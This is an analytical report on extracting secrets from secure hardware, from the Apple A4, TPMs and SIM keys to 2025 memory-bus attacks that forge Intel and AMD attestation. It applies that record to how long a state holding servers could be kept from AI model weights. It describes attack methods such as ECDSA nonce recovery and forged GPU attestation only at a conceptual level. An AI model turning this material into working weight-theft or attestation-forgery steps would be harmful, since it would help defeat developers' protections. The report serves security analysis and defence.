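The news site The Intercept (2015) published leaked abstracts from the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, a secret annual conference that the CIA sponsored. Researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons programme, had presented attempts to extract a key from Apple's A4 processor, the chip in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad.

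The researchers wanted the group ID, a secret key shared by all A4 chips. With it they could decrypt Apple's start-up software and search it for flaws they could exploit on every A4 product. Without it, they could read the software only by taking over a device through some other flaw. According to *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor*, the abstract of a March 2011 talk, the intelligence agencies relied on very few flaws, many of them already public, and Apple kept fixing them. Apple could not patch an extracted group ID, which would keep decrypting new A4 software for as long as Apple made it.

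One talk was about measuring the electromagnetic radiation from the encryption circuit of a working iPhone 4. The other, *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor*, was about removing the chip's layers to get at the key. Apple kept the design secret, but outside engineers had concluded that Samsung made the chip, so the speakers planned to compare it with known Samsung chips to find out where the key was stored and in what kind of memory. They thought electronic fuses would be suitable for storing it.

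The abstracts differ in how much the speakers claimed:

| Talk | Target | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Private keys in security chips (TPMs) from five makers | "Results" for extracting a key |
| March 2011, side channel | A4 group ID | Progress |
| March 2011, layer removal | A4 group ID | Progress in locating the key |
| 2012 | A4 and A5 processors | Nothing in writing |

Both A4 abstracts from 2011 contain the words "if successful", so the speakers probably did not have the key when they wrote them. The 2012 entry, Sandia National Laboratories' *Apple A4/A5 Application Processors Analysis*, has only contact information in place of an abstract. The speakers may have had a result too sensitive to write down, or nothing new to report.

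The claims about TPMs were stronger. In the abstract for *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (The Intercept, 2015), the speakers promised results on extracting a key by electromagnetic measurement while the chip was on the motherboard. Most of their methods were already public, but they had an unpublished attack that revealed private key information from a single measurement. A month earlier, Christopher Tarnovsky had publicly shown how he opened a TPM with a focused ion beam. The government team could apparently attack chips from more manufacturers without opening them, though it is unclear how many keys it recovered in full. In *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, Schneier (2015) warned that the abstract was much less definitive than press reports, which said the agencies could break Microsoft's disk encryption.

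University researchers later showed that the side-channel plan for the A4 could work. In *Let's Take it Offline*, Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues (2021) extracted the unique ID, a key specific to each device, from an iPhone 4. They used a known flaw in the boot ROM to run a program that sent data they chose to the encryption circuit. Then they unclipped the metal shield over the processor and recorded its electromagnetic radiation during hundreds of millions of encryptions. The extraction took three weeks, most of which they spent recording.

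To find the key, an attacker tries each possible value of one key byte and predicts a number the circuit would calculate with it. The right value gives the predictions that best match the measurements. Like the timing attack on the Xbox 360, this finds the key one byte at a time, so a 256-bit key takes only 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses. With the unique ID, Lisovets and colleagues could test passcodes on two graphics cards, which cut the search for an eight-digit code from 92 days to under three hours.

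The same circuit uses the group ID in the same way, so the method should extract that key too. Lisovets and colleagues thought the CIA's researchers had probably used a very similar attack, but the abstracts don't show that those researchers ever completed one. The hobbyist tihmstar (2022) announced a talk on retrieving both keys by electromagnetic measurement. He did not name the chip in his abstract, and his work may overlap with the 2021 study. Lisovets and colleagues made no claim about iPhones with Apple's later defences against such measurements.

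Leaked budget pages give some idea of the money available. The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015) reproduces the entry for a signals-intelligence project called Analysis of Target Systems, which had $35.1 million and more than 200 staff in the 2012 financial year. The project ran laboratories for reverse engineering hardware. Its goals for 2013 included new attacks on 50 commercial security products and extracting data from ten more hardware devices. Tarnovsky's reverse engineering would have cost about $200,000 commercially, so the whole budget would have paid for

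$35.1 million / $200,000 ≈ 175

jobs of that size. The real number must have been far smaller, because much of the project's work was on software and networks. The pages list goals, and don't record how many the project met.

### Encryption machines captured on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E, an aircraft that intercepted radio and radar signals. The damaged EP-3E landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 crew and 16 encryption devices on board. China held the crew for 11 days and kept the aircraft longer.

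The main evidence is a review that the Navy and the NSA finished in 2001. The Intercept's *Snowden documents reveal scope of secrets exposed to China in 2001* (2017) made the leaked review public. Before that publication, according to StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2003), the Navy had released a 120-page report that found it "highly probable" that some classified material had reached China, but did not assess the damage.

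The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP 3 Damage Assessment* rated the loss of encryption equipment and keys "low", meaning the United States could recover with a normal level of effort. The NSA had designed the devices assuming that an enemy would eventually get hold of them. The secret part was the key, which users normally changed every day. Before leaving the aircraft, the crew erased the keys from all 16 devices by overwriting the memory several times.

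The crew had also thrown out an estimated 95 per cent of the keys and codebooks they carried on paper or tape, and had torn up the rest by hand. US experts had shown that they could reassemble key tape torn like this, and some of the pieces were missing when the aircraft came back. Within 15 hours of the landing, the NSA had replaced every exposed communications key. This also made useless nearly a month's worth of future keys that the crew had not needed to bring.

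One key took much longer to replace. About 250,000 GPS users around the world shared it to check that the system's signals were genuine, and the US military did not finish replacing it until 12 April. Nobody had ever replaced it worldwide before. China could in theory have used the key to mislead those users with false signals, but the reviewers found no sign of this.

New keys could not protect messages already sent. If China had recorded US military traffic in the Pacific on 31 March and 1 April, and could reassemble the torn tape, it could have decrypted some of that traffic. The reviewers thought China would gain little, because the two days fell on a weekend and the messages at risk were short-lived tactical reports.

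The equipment for intercepting other countries' signals was a more serious loss. The reviewers rated the damage to tactical intelligence as "medium", meaning significant but recoverable with concerted effort. Much of the value was in software and technical data, and some programs came with source code that wasn't needed. The Navy had relied on crews to destroy such material before losing it, but this crew had little training in doing that. The reviewers concluded that the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft.

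The NSA was judging its own designs, but it did so in secret, and the reviewers criticised plenty of other things. Their low rating is therefore good evidence that an owner can lose a device without much harm if it holds no keys and the owner can quickly replace those used elsewhere. The rating is not evidence of how well China can open chips, because the reviewers assumed that China would fully exploit whatever it had, and the captured devices no longer contained any keys to extract.

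### Keys stolen outside the chip

A SIM card keeps its key inside the chip, but the mobile operator needs a copy to recognise the card and encrypt its calls. The Intercept (2015) reported that a joint unit of the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had broken into the computers of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and stolen keys. The report relied on a leaked GCHQ document from 2010. The unit believed it had Gemalto's "entire network", according to a passage quoted in Commsrisk's *NSA and GCHQ Steal Keys to SIM Cards*.

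Gemalto (2015) replied six days after the report. It accepted that the operation had probably happened, since it had detected sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011. But it said the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. They had tried to intercept keys in transit between suppliers and operators, and by 2010 Gemalto was using a secure transfer system with only rare exceptions. Gemalto also noted that, according to the leaked document, the method had failed against Pakistani networks, whose operators used the secure system.

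The Next Web (2015) reported that Gemalto also said it had never supplied four of the twelve operators in the document, including a Somali operator that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys. That would clear Gemalto of losing those keys, but the agencies could still have intercepted them from another supplier. According to Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys*, security researchers consulted by The Intercept thought Gemalto had greatly played down the attack. Six days was a short time to rule out a large theft from five years earlier, and Gemalto's business depended on customers trusting its keys.

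The dispute is mostly about how many keys the agencies got and from whom. Neither side suggests that they attacked the cards. Even at six hours a chip, the faster of Tarnovsky's times once he had developed his attack, extracting 300,000 keys one by one would take

300,000 × 6 hours = 1.8 million hours

or about 205 years of continuous work, and someone would first have to collect the cards from their users. Copying a list of keys takes moments. Per-device keys make it slow to attack the chips, but they are no help if somebody keeps all the keys on an ordinary computer or sends them by an insecure route.

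Sandia's researchers also looked for ways round Apple's chips. In 2012 they presented an altered version of Xcode, the program developers use to write iPhone apps. They claimed it could make apps send data to a listening post, and could hide a developer's private key inside the finished app. The Intercept noted it was unclear how the agencies would get developers to use it. The NSA also had a programme that used human agents to support its interception work, according to leaked papers in The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014).

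### Why the public record is so thin

An agency that breaks a device has good reasons to keep quiet. If the break became known, the maker could fix the flaw, and the people under surveillance could change their keys or buy something else. The Sandia researchers cared enough about such fixes to complain about Apple's. Agencies also have reasons to hide failures, because targets who learned which devices an agency can't open would know what to buy.

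Successes become public mainly through leaks, and failures usually only when an agency needs outside help, as when the FBI asked a court to make Apple unlock the San Bernardino iPhone. The Jamboree abstracts took three to five years to become public, and the EP-3E review took 16. The Intercept reported that the historian Jeffrey Richelson had tried for years to learn more about the aircraft's losses. All three cases also depend heavily on Snowden's leak, which reflects what he could copy and what journalists chose to publish, and covers the United States and Britain far better than China or Russia.

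Hearing nothing about a state's success therefore means very little. Suppose that there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has broken a certain chip, and that 5 per cent of such successes become public within ten years. After ten years of silence, the chance that the state has broken it is still

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49 per cent

The figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever few successes become public.

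Civilian records are more useful, because a state can do what civilians do. It can hire people with the same skills, buy the same equipment and read the same papers. If civilians publish a break *C* months after a device's release, and a state needs *r* months to reproduce the method, then a state that is trying to break the device will succeed after

*S* ≤ *C* + *r*

months. The state may succeed much sooner, since it can start at release, spend more and perhaps obtain the maker's design documents. The civilian time is thus roughly an upper bound on the state's time.

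The bound applies only if the state tries to open the device. An agency may ignore a device because none of its targets use it, or because stealing the keys from an operator is easier. The agency must also be able to repeat the attack on the device it wants to open, which is harder when it has captured only one machine of a rare type.

The public record gives rough lower and upper limits on how long a state would have needed to extract the A4's key. The Sandia researchers apparently still lacked the group ID in March 2011, about nine months after the iPhone 4 went on sale in June 2010. Lisovets and colleagues published their attack in July 2021. A state that kept trying would therefore have needed between about nine months and a little over 11 years, unless another agency already had the key in 2011. The upper figure is probably much too high, because the university team needed only three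 weeks of work on the phone to recover its key, and few people outside the agencies had much reason to attack such an old phone earlier.

If nobody has published an extraction, as with the keys in the iPhone 12 and later models, *C* is unknown and the formula gives no upper bound.

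## Physical attacks on server processors that guard AI workloads

Researchers have published several attacks, most of them in autumn 2025, that extract secrets from the server processors that guard AI models. A developer that runs its model on someone else's servers has to decrypt the weights there, while the operator controls the building, the operating system and the circuit boards. Chip makers sell trusted execution environments to protect the weights from the operator.

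### Encrypted memory and a signed statement

A processor with this feature handles unencrypted data only inside its own package and encrypts whatever it sends to the memory modules on the circuit board. Intel's SGX, which CyberLink used to guard disc keys, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system.

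Encrypted memory is little use to customers who can't tell whether the distant machine has it. They rely on attestation, a signed statement of what is running:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software as it starts.
2. It signs the hash with an attestation key, which comes from a secret in the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker and compares the hash with the expected one.
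4. If both are right, the customer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The arrangement depends on keeping the attestation key secret. Anyone who has the key can sign a statement about any software on any computer, and step 3 will succeed. Each device has its own key, but the theft of one can do as much harm as the theft of a global secret, because a customer who accepts any genuine processor will accept whatever the thief signs until the maker revokes the key.

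The chip may not hold the only copy of its attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the maker knows either the key or the secret behind it, which lets it issue the certificate. A developer's review, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, suggests that a government could secretly order a maker to hand over such keys, but calls this speculative.

### Why equal data must not look equal

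Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext depends on the key, the data and the address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address, and someone watching the wires sees 7F, 7F, C2, 7F. The watcher knows that the third answer differs from the others. If they know that the first was "yes", they can read all four without learning the encryption key.

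This works only for data with few possible values. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough to hold eight two-byte weights, which have too many possible combinations to list. Attacking the signing of a statement is much more practical. An ECDSA signature uses a secret random number, *m*, and the software often processes it a few bits at a time, fetching one of a small set of stored values for each piece. With four-bit pieces, there are 16 stored values, and a 256-bit number takes 64 fetches. A watcher who can recognise all 16 values in encrypted form can read *m* from the fetches and calculate the private key, as with Sony's signatures, but needs only one signature to do so.

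Intel's earlier SGX for PCs varied the encryption at every write, so repeated data looked different each time. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and Intel gave up the varying encryption to reach a terabyte on servers, about 2,000 times as much.

Even the PC version of SGX did not encrypt the addresses it sent to memory. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded these addresses. The addresses alone revealed confidential data, because the order in which a spell checker looks up words in its dictionary depends on the text.

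### Battering RAM and WireTap on DDR4

The 2025 attacks followed a cheaper one, BadRAM, published in December 2024. It made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which is called aliasing, so an attacker could reach protected data through an unprotected address. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) puts the cost at about $10. The attack needed access to a memory module only once and broke the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP.

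Intel's server SGX already had a defence, described in *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025). The processor uses a spare bit in error-correcting memory to mark data that belongs to SGX. An ordinary program that reads marked data gets a fixed value instead. If SGX finds unmarked data where its own should be, the processor disables SGX. AMD added a check for aliases that runs when the server starts.

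Battering RAM got past the start-up check because its interposer created the aliases only after the check had run. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed it, and KU Leuven puts the cost at less than €50. According to Intel, the attackers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will. TDX was a harder target because it can store a 28-bit check value with the data. A random alteration would match that value about once in 268 million attempts, and a simple interposer that replays old data can't replay the check value with it.

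WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded encrypted SGX memory without changing it, so a check for altered data would not have stopped the attack. It built a dictionary of what known values looked like when encrypted and obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. The key was enough to join a test version of the Secret blockchain and receive its shared seed.

### TEE.fail on DDR5

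Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster, so its traffic is harder to record. Less than a month after WireTap, Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker could record DDR5 traffic too.

| Attack | Memory | Protections attacked | Equipment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Reading and writing of SGX memory, false SEV-SNP attestation |
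| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Direct access to the server | SGX signing key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Direct access and control of the operating system | Intel attestation key, and a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine |

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from an Intel server that had every update and Intel's highest trust rating. They could then use it to sign statements for SGX or TDX on a computer that was using neither. Not counting the months of research that preceded it, the attack takes about 15 minutes according to the developer's review, or three minutes according to a news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

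The attack on AMD was less severe than the one on Intel. Sakurai points out that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe their use. AMD keeps its keys in a separate security processor, and Chuang and colleagues did not extract them, but they did take a signing key from ordinary encryption software running in a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the server's own software, but it does not hide that memory from someone monitoring the memory bus.

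In August 2021 researchers in Berlin showed that a voltage glitch let them run their own code on AMD's security processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on the same generation of server chips, code-named Milan, that extracted the seed from which each chip derives its attestation keys. Replacing those keys through a firmware update does not help much if the attacker has the seed.

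Earlier work had estimated that equipment for watching a memory bus would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent at most about $1,000 on second-hand parts. Microsoft had made a similar misjudgement about the original Xbox's wiring.

### What the attack showed about Nvidia's accelerators

AI models run mostly on accelerators, and Nvidia introduced its own version of these protections for them with the Hopper generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this version works only with a server processor that supports TDX or AMD's equivalent. Data travels encrypted between the processor and the accelerator. The accelerator has a key in its fuses, runs only start-up code that Nvidia has signed, and produces its own attestation.

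Chuang and colleagues left all of that intact. They used the stolen Intel key to forge the server processor's attestation, then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed the checks while running with no protection. Both used dstack, a toolkit for putting software into protected virtual machines.

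A customer deceived by the forgery would send the decryption key to an unprotected computer, where the operator could copy the weights. The forgery would not expose weights already inside a genuine accelerator, and the researchers did not extract Nvidia's key or read an accelerator's memory.

Reading an accelerator's memory is harder than tapping a server's main memory. Server memory comes in modules that plug into sockets, and an attacker can fit an interposer between module and socket. A data-centre accelerator keeps its working memory in stacks of chips sealed in the same package as the processor, so there is no socket. Each stack has about a thousand data connections, compared with 64 on an ordinary module, and they are far too small to reach with a soldering iron. An attacker would have to open the package while the chip was running, and would ruin accelerators costing tens of thousands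 of dollars each while practising. De Meulemeester and Wilke list memory integrated in this way as one of two sound countermeasures, along with stronger encryption. Integrated memory has limited capacity, however, and cannot be expanded later.

The package matters because the accelerator decrypts data on arrival and keeps it in what Nertney and Mandakolathur call "internal protected storage". The design is also hard for outsiders to assess. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) notes that Nvidia ships parts of the system only as binaries, and that data moves between processor and accelerator by several paths.

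As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a physical reading of a data-centre accelerator's packaged memory. The nearest work that year, *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt models on small Nvidia modules for robots. These modules have memory outside the processor's package, and the attack did not extract weights. Other researchers have corrupted the memory of Nvidia graphics cards with Rowhammer, which flips bits by rapidly reading neighbouring rows. *BlockJack* (2026) lists five such attacks, but software triggers them, so they provide little evidence of what an owner could do with instruments.

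### Certificates of ownership in place of a hardware fix

Intel, responding to *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, responding to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both said that such physical attacks are outside what their products claim to stop. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors, so the flaw will remain for the life of those servers. Sakurai did not expect a robust hardware fix in 2026.

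The industry has turned to proving who owns a machine. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the owner signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the customer checks the certificate along with the attestation. AMD has a similar scheme for cloud companies. Sakurai's version works with several makers' processors and adds about five milliseconds to each check. A stolen key then fails the check unless it came from a machine on the trusted owner's list.

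These certificates help a customer who trusts the servers' owner, such as a large cloud company, to keep strangers away from them. They don't protect against an owner who is the attacker, because the owner can certify its own machines and then open them. Sakurai explicitly excludes that case.

According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends encryption across a whole rack. This should make the connections between chips harder to tap, but encrypting them does not by itself change how a server processor encrypts its memory.

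### How long the protections lasted

The table counts months from release to a published attack that needed physical access. The attacks gained very different things.

| Protection | Released | Published attack | Months | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX on PCs | August 2015 | December 2019 | 52 | Memory addresses |
| SEV-SNP on AMD's Milan | March 2021 | August 2021 | 5 | Control of the security processor |
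| SGX on servers | April 2021 | September 2025 | 53 | Attestation key |
| TDX | January 2023 | October 2025 | 33 | Attestation key |
| SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 | A signing key from a virtual machine |
| Nvidia's Hopper attestation | July 2023 (early access) | October 2025 | 27 | False proof of protection |
| Nvidia's Hopper packaged memory | July 2023 (early access) | None by November 2026 | More than 40 | Nothing published |

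The five processor protections lasted a median of 33 months, against 3.5 months for the consumer devices on Steil's slide. The processor median depends on which attack counts. If Milan's time is measured to BadRAM instead of the Berlin glitch, it rises from 5 months to 45, and the median also becomes 45. None of the protections with a published break lasted nearly as long as the Xbox One's boot ROM.

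The longer times are weak evidence that servers are better protected than consoles. Researchers broke server SGX, TDX and the Zen 5 version of SEV-SNP within about a month of one another, so their times to break differ mainly because the products went on sale up to three and a half years apart. The attacks exploited the same kind of encryption, in use since 2021, and came when someone found that the equipment was cheap. An operator could have done the same thing at any time before then without publishing it.

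In more than three years, no published work has read data from Hopper's packaged memory. Few academic laboratories can afford to destroy such accelerators, and there is no record of how many have tried to read the memory.

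## What the record implies for model weights held by a state

A state could gain possession of servers containing a foreign developer's model by hosting or seizing them. The table lists the devices whose records help estimate how long the weights would stay secret. Times run from a device's release to the first public break of the kind listed, so they exclude private breaks.

| Device | Released | First public break | What attackers gained | Attackers | Could the maker renew protection? |
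|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSkyB 09 card | May 1994 | By 1995 (under 17 months) | Working clones | Commercial pirates | Yes, with new cards |
| DirecTV H card | Late 1996 | Within months | Every channel, on altered cards | Pirates | Yes, with new cards |
| HDCP version 1 | 2000 | September 2010 (126 months) | Master key | Hobbyists, by their own account | New devices only |
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 (6 months) | Shared key | One doctoral student | New consoles only |
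| AACS discs | 2005 | December 2006 (under 24 months) | Film keys | Hobbyists | New discs only |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Late 2006 (about 12 months) | Own code | Hobbyists | Yes, until the 2011 reset glitch |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 (38 months) | Hypervisor access, then signing keys | Hobbyists | Partly |
| Wii | November 2006 | December 2007 (13 months) | Shared key, own code | Hobbyists | Not in the bootloader |
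| Infineon secure elements | About 2010 | 2024 (about 168 months) | Private signing key | Security company | New units only |
| iPhone 4 unique ID | June 2010 | July 2021 (133 months) | Per-device key | University researchers | No |
| PlayStation Vita key circuit | 2012 | Early 2019 (about 84 months) | 278 keys | One researcher, using others' work | No |
| Xbox One, 2013 chip | November 2013 | March 2026 (148 months) | Boot ROM control, use of its keys | One researcher | New chips only |
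| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 (13 months) | Own code from the boot ROM | Several hobbyist groups | New consoles only |
| iPhone XS boot ROM | September 2018 | June 2026 (93 months) | Own code, but no enclave keys | Security company | New models only |
| Intel SGX on servers | April 2021 | September 2025 (53 months) | Attestation key | University researchers | Not in existing processors |
| Intel TDX | January 2023 | October 2025 (33 months) | Attestation key | University researchers | Not in existing processors |
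| RP2350 | August 2024 | December 2024 (4 to 5 months) | Stored secret | Prize entrants | New chips only |
| IBM 4758, physical defences | By 1999 | None published | Nothing known | None known | Untested |
| Xbox One, later chips | From late 2014 | None published | Nothing known | None known | Untested |
| iPhone 12 and later, passcode limit and keys | Autumn 2020 | None published | Nothing known | Forensic companies | Untested |
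| Nvidia Hopper, packaged memory | July 2023 | None published (over 40 months) | Nothing known | None known | Untested |

Attackers broke 17 of these 21 systems, in a median time of 33 months. That is nearly ten times the median on Steil's slide, largely because the table includes hard-to-reach keys and chips that few people attacked. The maker could restore full protection to equipment already in use in only three cases. Two were pay-TV systems with replaceable cards, and the third was the Xbox 360 before the reset glitch.

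### Three premises and their best counter-cases

The argument that a state would eventually get the weights has three premises:

1. Owners have usually reached the secrets in devices they held.
2. A resourceful state has more money, more sample chips and more skill than the people who did this.
3. The state needs to copy the weights only once.

If all three are true, hardware can delay the state but can't be relied on to keep the weights secret permanently.

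No one has published a way around the limit on passcode attempts on the iPhone 12 and later models, which is the best evidence against the claim that owners usually defeat the hardware. But a server that answers questions all day is more like a phone that someone has already unlocked, and forensic tools do extract data from those. Hopper's packaged memory is a closer comparison, but few people can afford to attack it. The table is also biased towards the claim, because devices that nobody cared about seldom have a published history.

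*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, plans for an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of published work. If an accelerator costs $40,000, ruining 100 of them for practice would cost $4 million, or 0.4 per cent of the maximum budget.

A large agency can lack the right skill when it needs it, as the FBI did at first with the San Bernardino iPhone. Skorobogatov later used cheap parts to reset the counter for passcode guesses on the same model. The FBI got into the phone within four months, without Apple's help, so the case is a good reason not to assume that a state will succeed quickly, but it does not suggest that a state will keep failing where a civilian can succeed.

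The size of the model is the main complication for the claim that one copy is enough. A trillion weights of one byte each take up a terabyte, so a model of that size needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Suppose that an attacker can read each accelerator's memory with an 80 per cent chance of success and gets only one try at each. The chance of collecting the whole model is

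0.8¹³ ≈ 5 per cent

The attacker would probably get more tries, though, because other servers running the model hold the same pieces. An attacker who obtains the key to the encrypted file doesn't need to read the accelerators. Splitting the model slows the theft, but the attacker still needs only one complete copy.

All three premises hold, but only as statements about what is likely. They don't establish whether the delay would last weeks or decades, or whether the weights would still be worth stealing afterward.

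### What a constant monthly chance would mean

A simple model assumes that a design has the same chance of being broken every month. If the median time to break is *m* months, the chance of a break within *t* months is

1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*)

With the 3.5-month median from Steil's slide, the chance of a break within a year is

1 − 0.5^(12/3.5) ≈ 91 per cent

If the Xbox One's 148 months were the median, it would be

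1 − 0.5^(12/148) ≈ 5 per cent

Neither number is a forecast. The 3.5 months come from popular consumer products released by 2010, and most of those breaks let people run their own programs, which is a different task from copying weights from an accelerator. The 148 months come from one console, which stands out because it lasted so long. Even without that selection bias, one device lasting 148 months would be unsurprising if the median survival time were anywhere between about 3 and 170 years.

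The chance of success is also unlikely to be constant. A team that learns from each failure has a better chance in its second year than in its first. Discoveries tend to come in clusters, as the attacks on server memory did in autumn 2025.

A developer who can't tell whether the hardware is weak or strong might consider a median time to a break of 3.5 months and one of 148 months equally likely. The chance of a break in the first year is then 48 per cent. If the hardware survives that year, the probability that it is strong rises to 91 per cent, and the chance of a break in the second year falls to 13 per cent. But a state would keep its success secret, so a first year with no reported break should reassure the developer very little.

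A state that can buy the same accelerator on the open market can also develop its attack before the weights arrive, by practising on its own units. If each device had its own key, the state would still have to repeat the attack on the developer's servers, but Tarnovsky needed only hours to open another chip after months on the first. If a developer moved a model onto Hopper servers in November 2026, the state could have been studying the chip since July 2023.

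The table shows how much a 24-month head start matters. Its middle row uses 33 months, the median for the broken systems in the first table.

| Median time to break | Break within 12 months of starting | Attack ready when weights arrive, after 24 months' work | Attack ready 12 months after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 91% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 33 months | 22% | 40% | 53% |
| 148 months | 5% | 11% | 16% |

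Security depends on how long the attacker has had the chip's design, which may be much longer than the servers have been in the building. A developer can reduce this head start by using each new generation of chips as soon as it appears, or remove it by using a chip that outsiders can't buy.

### How long a stolen copy stays valuable

A delay of a year may be enough if the weights lose most of their value in that time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of AI capability, and has measured how long each top-ranked model held the lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The median lead for the 17 models that ranked first after GPT-4, up to June 2026, was about seven weeks.

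Those leads somewhat understate how long a model stays valuable. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and customers don't abandon a model the day a slightly better one appears. A better measure is the time until the release of an equally good open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download a replacement for the stolen copy.

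Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score. Epoch says the real lag may be longer because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

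The value of stolen weights also depends on how far behind the thief is. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A state whose developers are seven months behind would save about that much time by copying a model's weights on the day of its release, but would usually save none by copying them a year later.

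These shelf lives are short compared with most of the times to break in the first table. If the median time to break is 33 months and the attacker has no head start, the chance of a break within four months is 8 per cent. A 24-month head start raises it to 44 per cent, of which 40 points come from attacks that are ready on the day the weights arrive. A short shelf life therefore protects a developer well against an attacker who starts from nothing, but poorly against one who has already broken the chip.

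### Dangerous capability lasts longer than the lead

A model can lose its commercial value and still be as good as ever at breaking into computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months.

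A model that lags by a few months can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, AISI had recorded some of the largest jumps in ability it had seen, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

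A model that lags behind the best closed models can still do harm. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 per release. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. Defenders lose that time if someone steals the closed weights on the first day.

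Once an equally capable open model exists, the danger remains, but a stolen copy adds little to it. If developers decide that a model is too dangerous to release and nobody publishes an equivalent, a stolen copy could stay rare and dangerous for years. The average lag does not apply to such a model. A thief with the weights also avoids the developer's monitoring and account bans, and AISI notes that training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse.

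Even a few months with a copy could have lasting effects. Thiergart and colleagues expect the economic value of leading models to come increasingly from automating AI research inside the company that built them. If such automation works well, a state could use a stolen model to help build its successor, and would still benefit from the theft after the stolen model was out of date. When deciding how long the weights must stay secret, the developer should therefore consider what the model can do as well as how soon a competitor will catch up.

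### What helps the developer and what helps the state

Unlike a console maker, a developer can insist on inspecting the servers, supply only a small number of them, and keep the decryption keys elsewhere until it has verified what each server is running.

Inspection works best against attacks that leave damage. If inspectors count and examine all 1,000 accelerators at a site, the operator can't easily explain 50 ruined ones. Inspection works less well against an interposer that the operator can remove before a visit, and the state can practise destructive attacks on chips it bought elsewhere. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way for parties that don't trust each other to check how AI hardware is being used. Its design requires guards, access controls and inspection rather than relying on seals or signing keys alone. A state that has seized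 the servers, or decides to break its agreement, can keep the inspectors out.

Supplying the state with few servers helps only if the chip is also hard to get elsewhere. Otherwise the state can practise its attack on chips from other sources before trying it on the servers that hold the weights.

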